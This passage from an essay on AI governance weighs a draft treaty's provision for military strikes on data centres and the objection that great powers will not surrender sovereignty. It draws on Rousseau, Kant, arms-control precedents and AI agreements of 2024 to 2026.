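With *s* = 0.8, *e* = 0.2 and *W* = 80, the right side is 16. A government that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, with *D* = 100, will attack even when *b* is only 0.32, because the left side is then 25.6. A government that sees superintelligence as an ordinary military advantage, with *D* = 10, will not attack even when *b* is 0.9. The threat therefore deters only if the target thinks it faces a government that expects catastrophe, and such a government is also the most likely to bomb an innocent site.

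An attack on a real enemy can still kill many people by mistake. Early reports from Iran said a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 115 children. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, puts the toll at nearly 200 children and teachers and sees the strike as a warning about acting quickly on faulty intelligence. Article XII would also put governments under pressure to act quickly, since a breakout might leave them only weeks to respond. The threat of attack could also lead a government to hide its data centres or build them among civilians, much as Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, warn that where data centres are built in peacetime may determine the risks to civilians in war.

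The limits on the purpose of force would be hard to enforce once fighting began. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and the campaign ended with the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China, which had let the resolution pass, complained that NATO had gone beyond it. Officials had justified the campaign against Iran by the threat from its missiles and nuclear programme, but in 2026 Netanyahu said that regime change was an aim of the campaign, an aim that Article XII would prohibit.

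Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, also warn that a superintelligence might emerge while war is still normal and be used to wage it. A treaty that led to frequent strikes would make war more normal. Supporters of Article XII would answer that a credible threat should rarely have to be carried out.

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their programmes. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, and decided against it. China and the United States can now both answer an attack with nuclear weapons. In the formula, raising *e* to 0.5 and *W* to 100 means that even a government with *D* = 100 should not attack unless it is more than 62.5 per cent sure. If a government struck a data centre in western China, Chinese commanders would have minutes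 to decide whether the missiles were heading for their nuclear forces. China would have promised under Article XII not to retaliate, but its commanders would not know whether the attack was a Protective Action or the start of a war.

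## The objection that states will not surrender power

Nobody can safely bomb a data centre in the United States or China, so a treaty that limits those two countries depends on their consent. An old objection to binding agreements is that powerful states will never consent. People who raise this objection often conflate three claims that need different answers: that rulers will refuse, that nobody has the right to force them, and that an executive strong enough to compel states could become a tyrant.

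### Rousseau's verdict on rulers

After presenting Saint-Pierre's federation as persuasively as he could, Rousseau wrote another essay explaining why no ruler would join it. The essay first appeared in 1782, after his death, and Vaughan included it in *A Lasting Peace*. Rousseau thought the plan was sound. He argued that if the federation existed for a single day, it would last for ever, because its members would learn from experience how much they gained. But he expected princes to resist its creation as hard as they would defend it once it existed.

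Rousseau explains this by distinguishing a ruler's real interest, which lasting peace serves, from his apparent interest, which is to obey no law even if that leaves him at the mercy of chance. In Rousseau's view, kings want only to rule more land abroad and to rule more absolutely at home. The federation would prevent both, because it would freeze their borders and could not protect a prince from rebellion without also protecting his subjects from him. His ministers would object too, because war makes them indispensable and gives them posts and monopolies to hand out. Rousseau concludes that nothing about the plan is impracticable "except its adoption by these men".

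Rousseau was describing hereditary monarchs, whereas an elected government answers to people who suffer from its mistakes. Finke thinks the public in the United States and Britain may well support limits on AI, though he found little data from most other countries. But one of Rousseau's arguments applies to any government with a rival. He observes that peace benefits every state, and that a ruler who wants to be stronger than his neighbours sees little value in a benefit they all share.

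Suppose a treaty that halts AI development makes two states, Arda and Berin, each safer by 10. Arda gives up a technical lead worth 4 to it, and Berin gains another 4 because it no longer fears that lead. Arda is then 6 better off and Berin 14. If Arda cares only about its own gain, it signs. If it counts each unit that Berin gains as half a unit lost to itself, the treaty is worth 6 − 7 = −1 to Arda, and it refuses. The United States would be in Arda's position if, as Finke assumes, its models stay about seven months ahead of China's.

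Rousseau thought Henry IV of France might have succeeded in creating a European federation. In his account, Henry spent fifteen years filling his treasury and arsenals for it. He won allies by offering each of them something, such as Milan for the Duke of Savoy and secure independence for the Dutch, and they all wanted to humble the Habsburgs. An assassin killed him in 1610 before he could begin. Historians doubt that Henry ever had such a plan, which his minister Sully described in memoirs written long afterwards. Rousseau's point does not depend on the story. He thought states would federate only if each had a private reason to join or if someone forced them. He ended by wondering whether a federation created by revolution might do more harm at once than it could prevent over centuries.

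### Kant's league of free states

Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), agrees that rulers do not want a common authority, but he gives a reason not to impose one. He compares states to people who live without government and threaten one another simply by living close together. He thinks such people may force each other to accept common laws, but states may not, because each state already has its own legal constitution and has therefore left the lawless condition that justified the force. He also considers a state made up of states contradictory, since many nations under one lawgiver would become a single nation.

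Kant proposes a league of states that keep their freedom and promise to give up war for good. The league would gain no power over its members, who would not submit to common laws or coercion. He hopes it will form around one powerful republic and spread as other states choose to join.

Kant was not entirely satisfied with a league of states. Later in the article of *Perpetual Peace* that proposes the league, he writes that reason allows states only one way out of their lawless condition, which is to accept coercive public laws as individuals have done. They could then form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Because states refuse to do this, he settles for the league as a "negative substitute" and warns that war could break out again at any time.

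Kant's argument about force counts against coercing a state that has stayed out of a treaty, as the MIRI draft would allow, but not against a treaty that governments freely sign, however strict its penalties. Supporters of the draft could answer that a country's legal constitution protects its own citizens but not the neighbours whom its AI might endanger. Kant himself says that a state may demand, for its own security, that its neighbour enter a lawful relationship with it, though he does not explain what the state may do if the neighbour refuses.

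### An executive that nobody could resist

A world power might also be worse than the disorder it replaced. Kant preferred separate states, even with the constant risk of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He thought laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Kant was thinking of a ruler who conquers his neighbours, but Hamilton worried that a federal army might have the same result even if the states had agreed to create it.

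A simple comparison shows when an executive can be strong enough to compel any member and still weak enough for the members to resist. Let *v* be the largest member's share of all the members' military strength, as before, and let *F* be the executive's strength on the same scale. The executive can compel the largest member only if *F* is greater than *v*. The other members can resist the executive without that member's help only if *F* is less than 1 − *v*. Both conditions hold if

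*v* < *F* < 1 − *v*.

If the largest member has 20 per cent of the total, the executive can safely have anything between 20 and 80 per cent. If the largest has 45 per cent, the range shrinks to between 45 and 55. If it has half or more, no safe level exists, because any force that could compel it would also be stronger than everyone else combined. The calculation assumes that the other members would unite against a tyrant, which may be optimistic. It also leaves out power that does not come from soldiers. An agency that could switch off the world's AI chips might be able to coerce governments even if it had no army.

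Kant partly answers this objection with his argument that even a "race of devils" could form a state if they were intelligent, because a well-designed constitution makes selfish people check one another. Drafters could apply this to an international executive by giving inspection, judgment and punishment to separate bodies, or by dividing the keys that control chips among several governments. They could also limit the executive to one narrow task. But each of these protections gives a violator another place to obstruct enforcement. If members trust the executive very little, enforcement will therefore probably be slow, and it may come too late to stop a violator with a short breakout time.

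Under the MIRI draft, smaller members have the most reason to worry about tyranny, because the United States and China keep their vetoes and can together change the rules for everyone else.

### What joining a regime takes away

The word "surrender" suggests that a state either has its sovereignty or has lost it. *Who Killed Sovereignty?* (Perez, 1996) reviews two books that dispute what sovereignty means. One, by political scientists Michael Ross Fowler and Julie Marie Bunck, distinguishes a "chunk" theory from a "basket" theory. Under the chunk theory, a state has sovereignty in full or not at all, and signing a treaty is one way of using it. Under the basket theory, sovereignty is a collection of rights, and a state can give up some and keep the rest. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time of the review, had written that a state that accepts limits in a few fields keeps most of its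 freedom.

The basket theory makes it easier to say what a state would give up under an AI treaty. A compute threshold removes one right, the right to train very large models. Inspections remove some control over who enters the country's buildings. Advance consent to a military strike takes away far more, because protecting territory from attack is one of the main reasons for having a state. A government could reasonably accept the threshold but refuse to consent to a strike.

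In their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes argue that joining strict agreements need not reduce a state's power at all. They write that sovereignty today consists of "membership in reasonably good standing in the regimes" of international life. A regime is a set of rules and institutions for a particular subject, such as trade or air travel. A state that refuses every obligation keeps its legal independence but loses its markets and its say in rules that will affect it anyway. Chayes and Chayes expect regular reviews, argument and embarrassment to get most members to comply, and they think penalties are usually expensive and misguided.

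Richard Smith, the chief American negotiator on the ozone treaty, once had to take back a promise of aid to poorer countries. In an interview, he called it "the hardest thing he had ever had to do". Diplomats can feel shame over a broken promise, but Smith's government still withdrew the aid it had promised. Perez also doubts that such shame works equally well in every culture.

His main objection is that good standing counts for little when states disagree about basic values. His test case is North Korea's attempt to get nuclear weapons. He argues that treating it as a problem to manage through discussion described part of what happened, but that governments also needed the older language of breach and response. North Korea later left the NPT, tested a bomb and put up with the isolation that followed, which supports his objection.

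Perez also criticises the role that Chayes and Chayes give to experts. Chayes and Chayes want international bodies to protect officials who work on a treaty from pressure by their own foreign ministries. This may help a government keep its promises, but it gives decisions to specialists whom voters did not choose. A treaty on AI would be especially open to this criticism, because few people can judge whether a new training method is dangerous.

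The theory of Chayes and Chayes works best for states that are neither isolated nor very powerful. A middle-sized trading country needs to belong to many regimes and cannot write their rules alone. The theory works less well for North Korea, which had few memberships to lose, and for the United States, which is powerful enough to do without many of its memberships, as its plan to leave 66 international bodies suggests.

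### Courts and inspectors that states have accepted

Supporters of strong agreements can point to states that have accepted an authority above them. In 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg put their coal and steel industries under a common court and a High Authority whose decisions bound companies directly. Armies depended on coal and steel, and the founders hoped that common control would make another war between France and Germany materially impossible. This arrangement is probably the best precedent for common control of AI chips.

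Each government also had its own reasons to join. West Germany, still under Allied occupation, gained a more equal place in Europe, and France gained assured access to German coal. The experiment had limits. The same six governments signed a treaty for a European army in May 1952, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. Within seven years the six had created a common market instead.

The European Union's court grew out of the coal and steel court, and member states usually obey it. But EU treaties leave national security to each member state and give the court almost no say over foreign and defence policy. National judges have also kept some authority for themselves. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow an EU court ruling on bond purchases, saying the ruling went beyond the EU court's powers.

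Arms control provides better evidence about great powers. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors lived beside a former missile plant in Magna, Utah, and American inspectors lived beside one in Votkinsk, Russia. For thirteen years, they monitored what left the plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, most of which belonged to the United States and Russia.

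However, a 1998 US law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security. No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in the convention's first twenty-five years, so no such inspection tested that power.

These cases show that great powers will accept some intrusive controls. Washington and Moscow let foreigners inspect and count their weapons, and they agreed in advance on what to destroy. But neither let an international body decide later what else it must give up. The MIRI draft mostly follows this pattern for the United States and China, since inspectors would monitor their declared clusters but could not impose new limits without their consent.

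### Whether shared danger changes the calculation

Governments might surrender more power if they believed more strongly in catastrophic AI risk, which Finke assumes would make them care less about preserving their sovereignty. His precedent is the fear of nuclear war in the early 1960s. President Kennedy told the United Nations in 1961 that mankind had to end war or war would end mankind, and he reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke credits such fears with persuading states to accept IAEA inspections, which gave an international body unprecedented control.

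The history is less encouraging than he suggests. Kennedy made that speech in the same month that American and Soviet negotiators agreed on general disarmament, but neither government carried out the agreement. In early 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments tried to ban all nuclear tests. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. They settled that summer for a ban that left out underground tests, so neither had to admit any inspectors.

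The NPT requires IAEA inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. Fear did lead to intrusive inspections, but the great powers mostly applied them to other countries. It took both fear and a change of leadership in Moscow for the superpowers to let each other station inspectors next to a missile plant.

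The negotiations of 1946 are a harder test, because they failed even though they began less than a year after Hiroshima. The American and Soviet governments both understood what an atomic bomb could do, but their fear of each other outweighed their fear of the weapon. A bomb endangered its owner's enemies much more than its owner, so a government that feared atomic war had a strong reason to want bombs of its own.

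An uncontrollable superintelligence would be different, because it would endanger the country that built it. In Aarne and Petrie's model of two rivals, keeping an agreement is worth 1 and breaking it is worth *V* × (1 − *h*) × *f*, where *V* is the value of winning the race, *h* is the chance of catastrophe, and *f* is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first wins. If *V* = 3 and *f* = 0.5, a government keeps the agreement only if it believes that *h* is above one-third.

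For the agreement to hold, both governments have to believe that the risk of catastrophe is high enough. If Arda puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 to it, so it complies. If Berin puts the chance at 10 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.35 to it, so it races. Arda's fear may even help Berin, because Berin can expect Arda to hesitate. For the nuclear weapons of 1946, this chance, *h*, was close to zero, since a country could build a bomb without losing control of it.

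The failure in 1946 is therefore weak evidence of what governments would do if they all expected superintelligence to destroy them. It is much better evidence of what governments would do if they thought they could control one, because they would see it as Truman and Stalin saw the bomb. Finke does not show which kind of government will be in power. He argues that states willing to negotiate a limit on AI would probably share a strong fear of it, and he notes that leading AI figures from both the United States and China have signed a warning about the risk. But their signatures do not show what their governments believe, and the objection is that states will not be willing to negotiate.

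### Why a superpower would sign

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, a reader asked why any superpower would hand a body power that it could never take back. The reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had turned down such a plan even when the United States offered to give up its own bombs. If China proposed the agreement, Washington might accuse it of trying to slow American companies down. A president who did fear superintelligence would still have to persuade the politicians and business leaders who supported him. People who did not share that fear might see the coalition's authority over non-members as a power grab.

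Scher replied that the draft assumes a world in which at least some leaders are already very worried. Coalition members would then be keeping AI hardware away from everyone else. A government could join and get chips to run existing models, or stay out and either have no chips or risk interference with its AI projects. He did not expect refusing or withdrawing to look attractive under those conditions. But he had little confidence in the draft's withdrawal terms, which he said were outside his team's expertise and expected governments to negotiate at length. The reader answered that the main worry was how such an agreement would begin.

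Access to chips can persuade a country to join late, but it gives the founders much less reason to start. Suppose running existing AI is worth 20 to each state, and the freedom to develop more powerful models is worth another 12. Once Arda and Berin control the chip supply, Corva chooses between 20 inside the coalition and nothing outside it, so it joins. Before the coalition exists, Arda already has its own chips, so it chooses between 20 with the agreement and 32 without it. It will found the coalition only if it thinks the agreement brings at least 12 in added safety. Rousseau noticed the same gap between princes who would defend a federation and princes who would create one.

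The draft may require less of a founder than the reader thinks, because the vetoes mean that neither the United States nor China would be handing power to a body it could not control. Removing the vetoes would make the treaty stronger on paper but much less likely to get the two signatures it needs. The clearest sacrifice for a founder is in the terms of exit.

### What governments have agreed to so far

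The terms of the AI agreements that governments have already negotiated suggest how much authority they are now willing to give up. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding one, a convention on AI and human rights, on 17 May 2024. It does not limit how powerful a model may be. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, describes two large gaps. The convention exempts AI systems used for national security, and it lets each state decide whether to apply the rules directly to private companies or take other measures.

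The United States, which took part as a non-member of the Council of Europe, pushed for the choice about companies. Javadi thinks it might otherwise have left the talks. The European Union accepted the compromise, although its own AI law covers companies without such an option. The United States also had campaign groups excluded from the drafting committee. Even these mild terms have attracted few commitments. Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law, wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it.

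In 2024 Javadi thought it plausible that the United Nations would adopt a much stricter treaty, covering companies and military AI, which the United States and China would refuse to join. Governments did not attempt such a treaty. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. According to Magliveras, these bodies cannot produce binding rules, and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

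China has gone further in building an institution. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and on 16 July 2026 twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. If the organization's Council cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of the members voting can decide, so China would have no veto.

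China's acceptance of majority voting is only weak evidence against the objection, because China risks little by it. The organisation covers only civilian AI. Its tasks are to encourage cooperation, coordinate standards and help poorer countries get access to the technology, and none of them requires a member to stop a training run. Any member can leave with a year's notice. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day adopt binding rules, and he expects most Western governments to stay out.

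*Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang, argues for a stronger version. States would sign a general convention and add binding protocols as they agreed on them, with inspections modelled on the IAEA's. This answers the objection better than asking for everything at once, because governments could see how the organisation behaved before giving it more authority. But it could move only as fast as its most reluctant important member allowed, and AI may develop faster than the protocols. Huang also leaves military AI to separate treaties and domestic AI, which would include most of the dangerous training, to each state's own authority.

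The US federal government has been reluctant to bind even American companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a one-page agreement with the heads of six technology companies. He called it "morally binding". Nautilus reports that the accord is voluntary, lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for breaking it, although it does say that turning its steps into law may make sense later.

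Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, one of the signatories, had called for compulsory regulation and outside audits of every frontier AI company in the United States. So the government asked for less than at least one company had said it would accept. Nautilus also reports that Trump has called the fear of human extinction from AI a "hoax". A president who believes that would put *h* close to zero and have little reason to give up an American lead.

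Scher could fairly reply that his draft is meant for leaders much more frightened than this. Governments have changed their minds about a danger before, and several of the worst AI incidents so far became known only in 2026. That September the United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, also agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, though it commits them only to talk.
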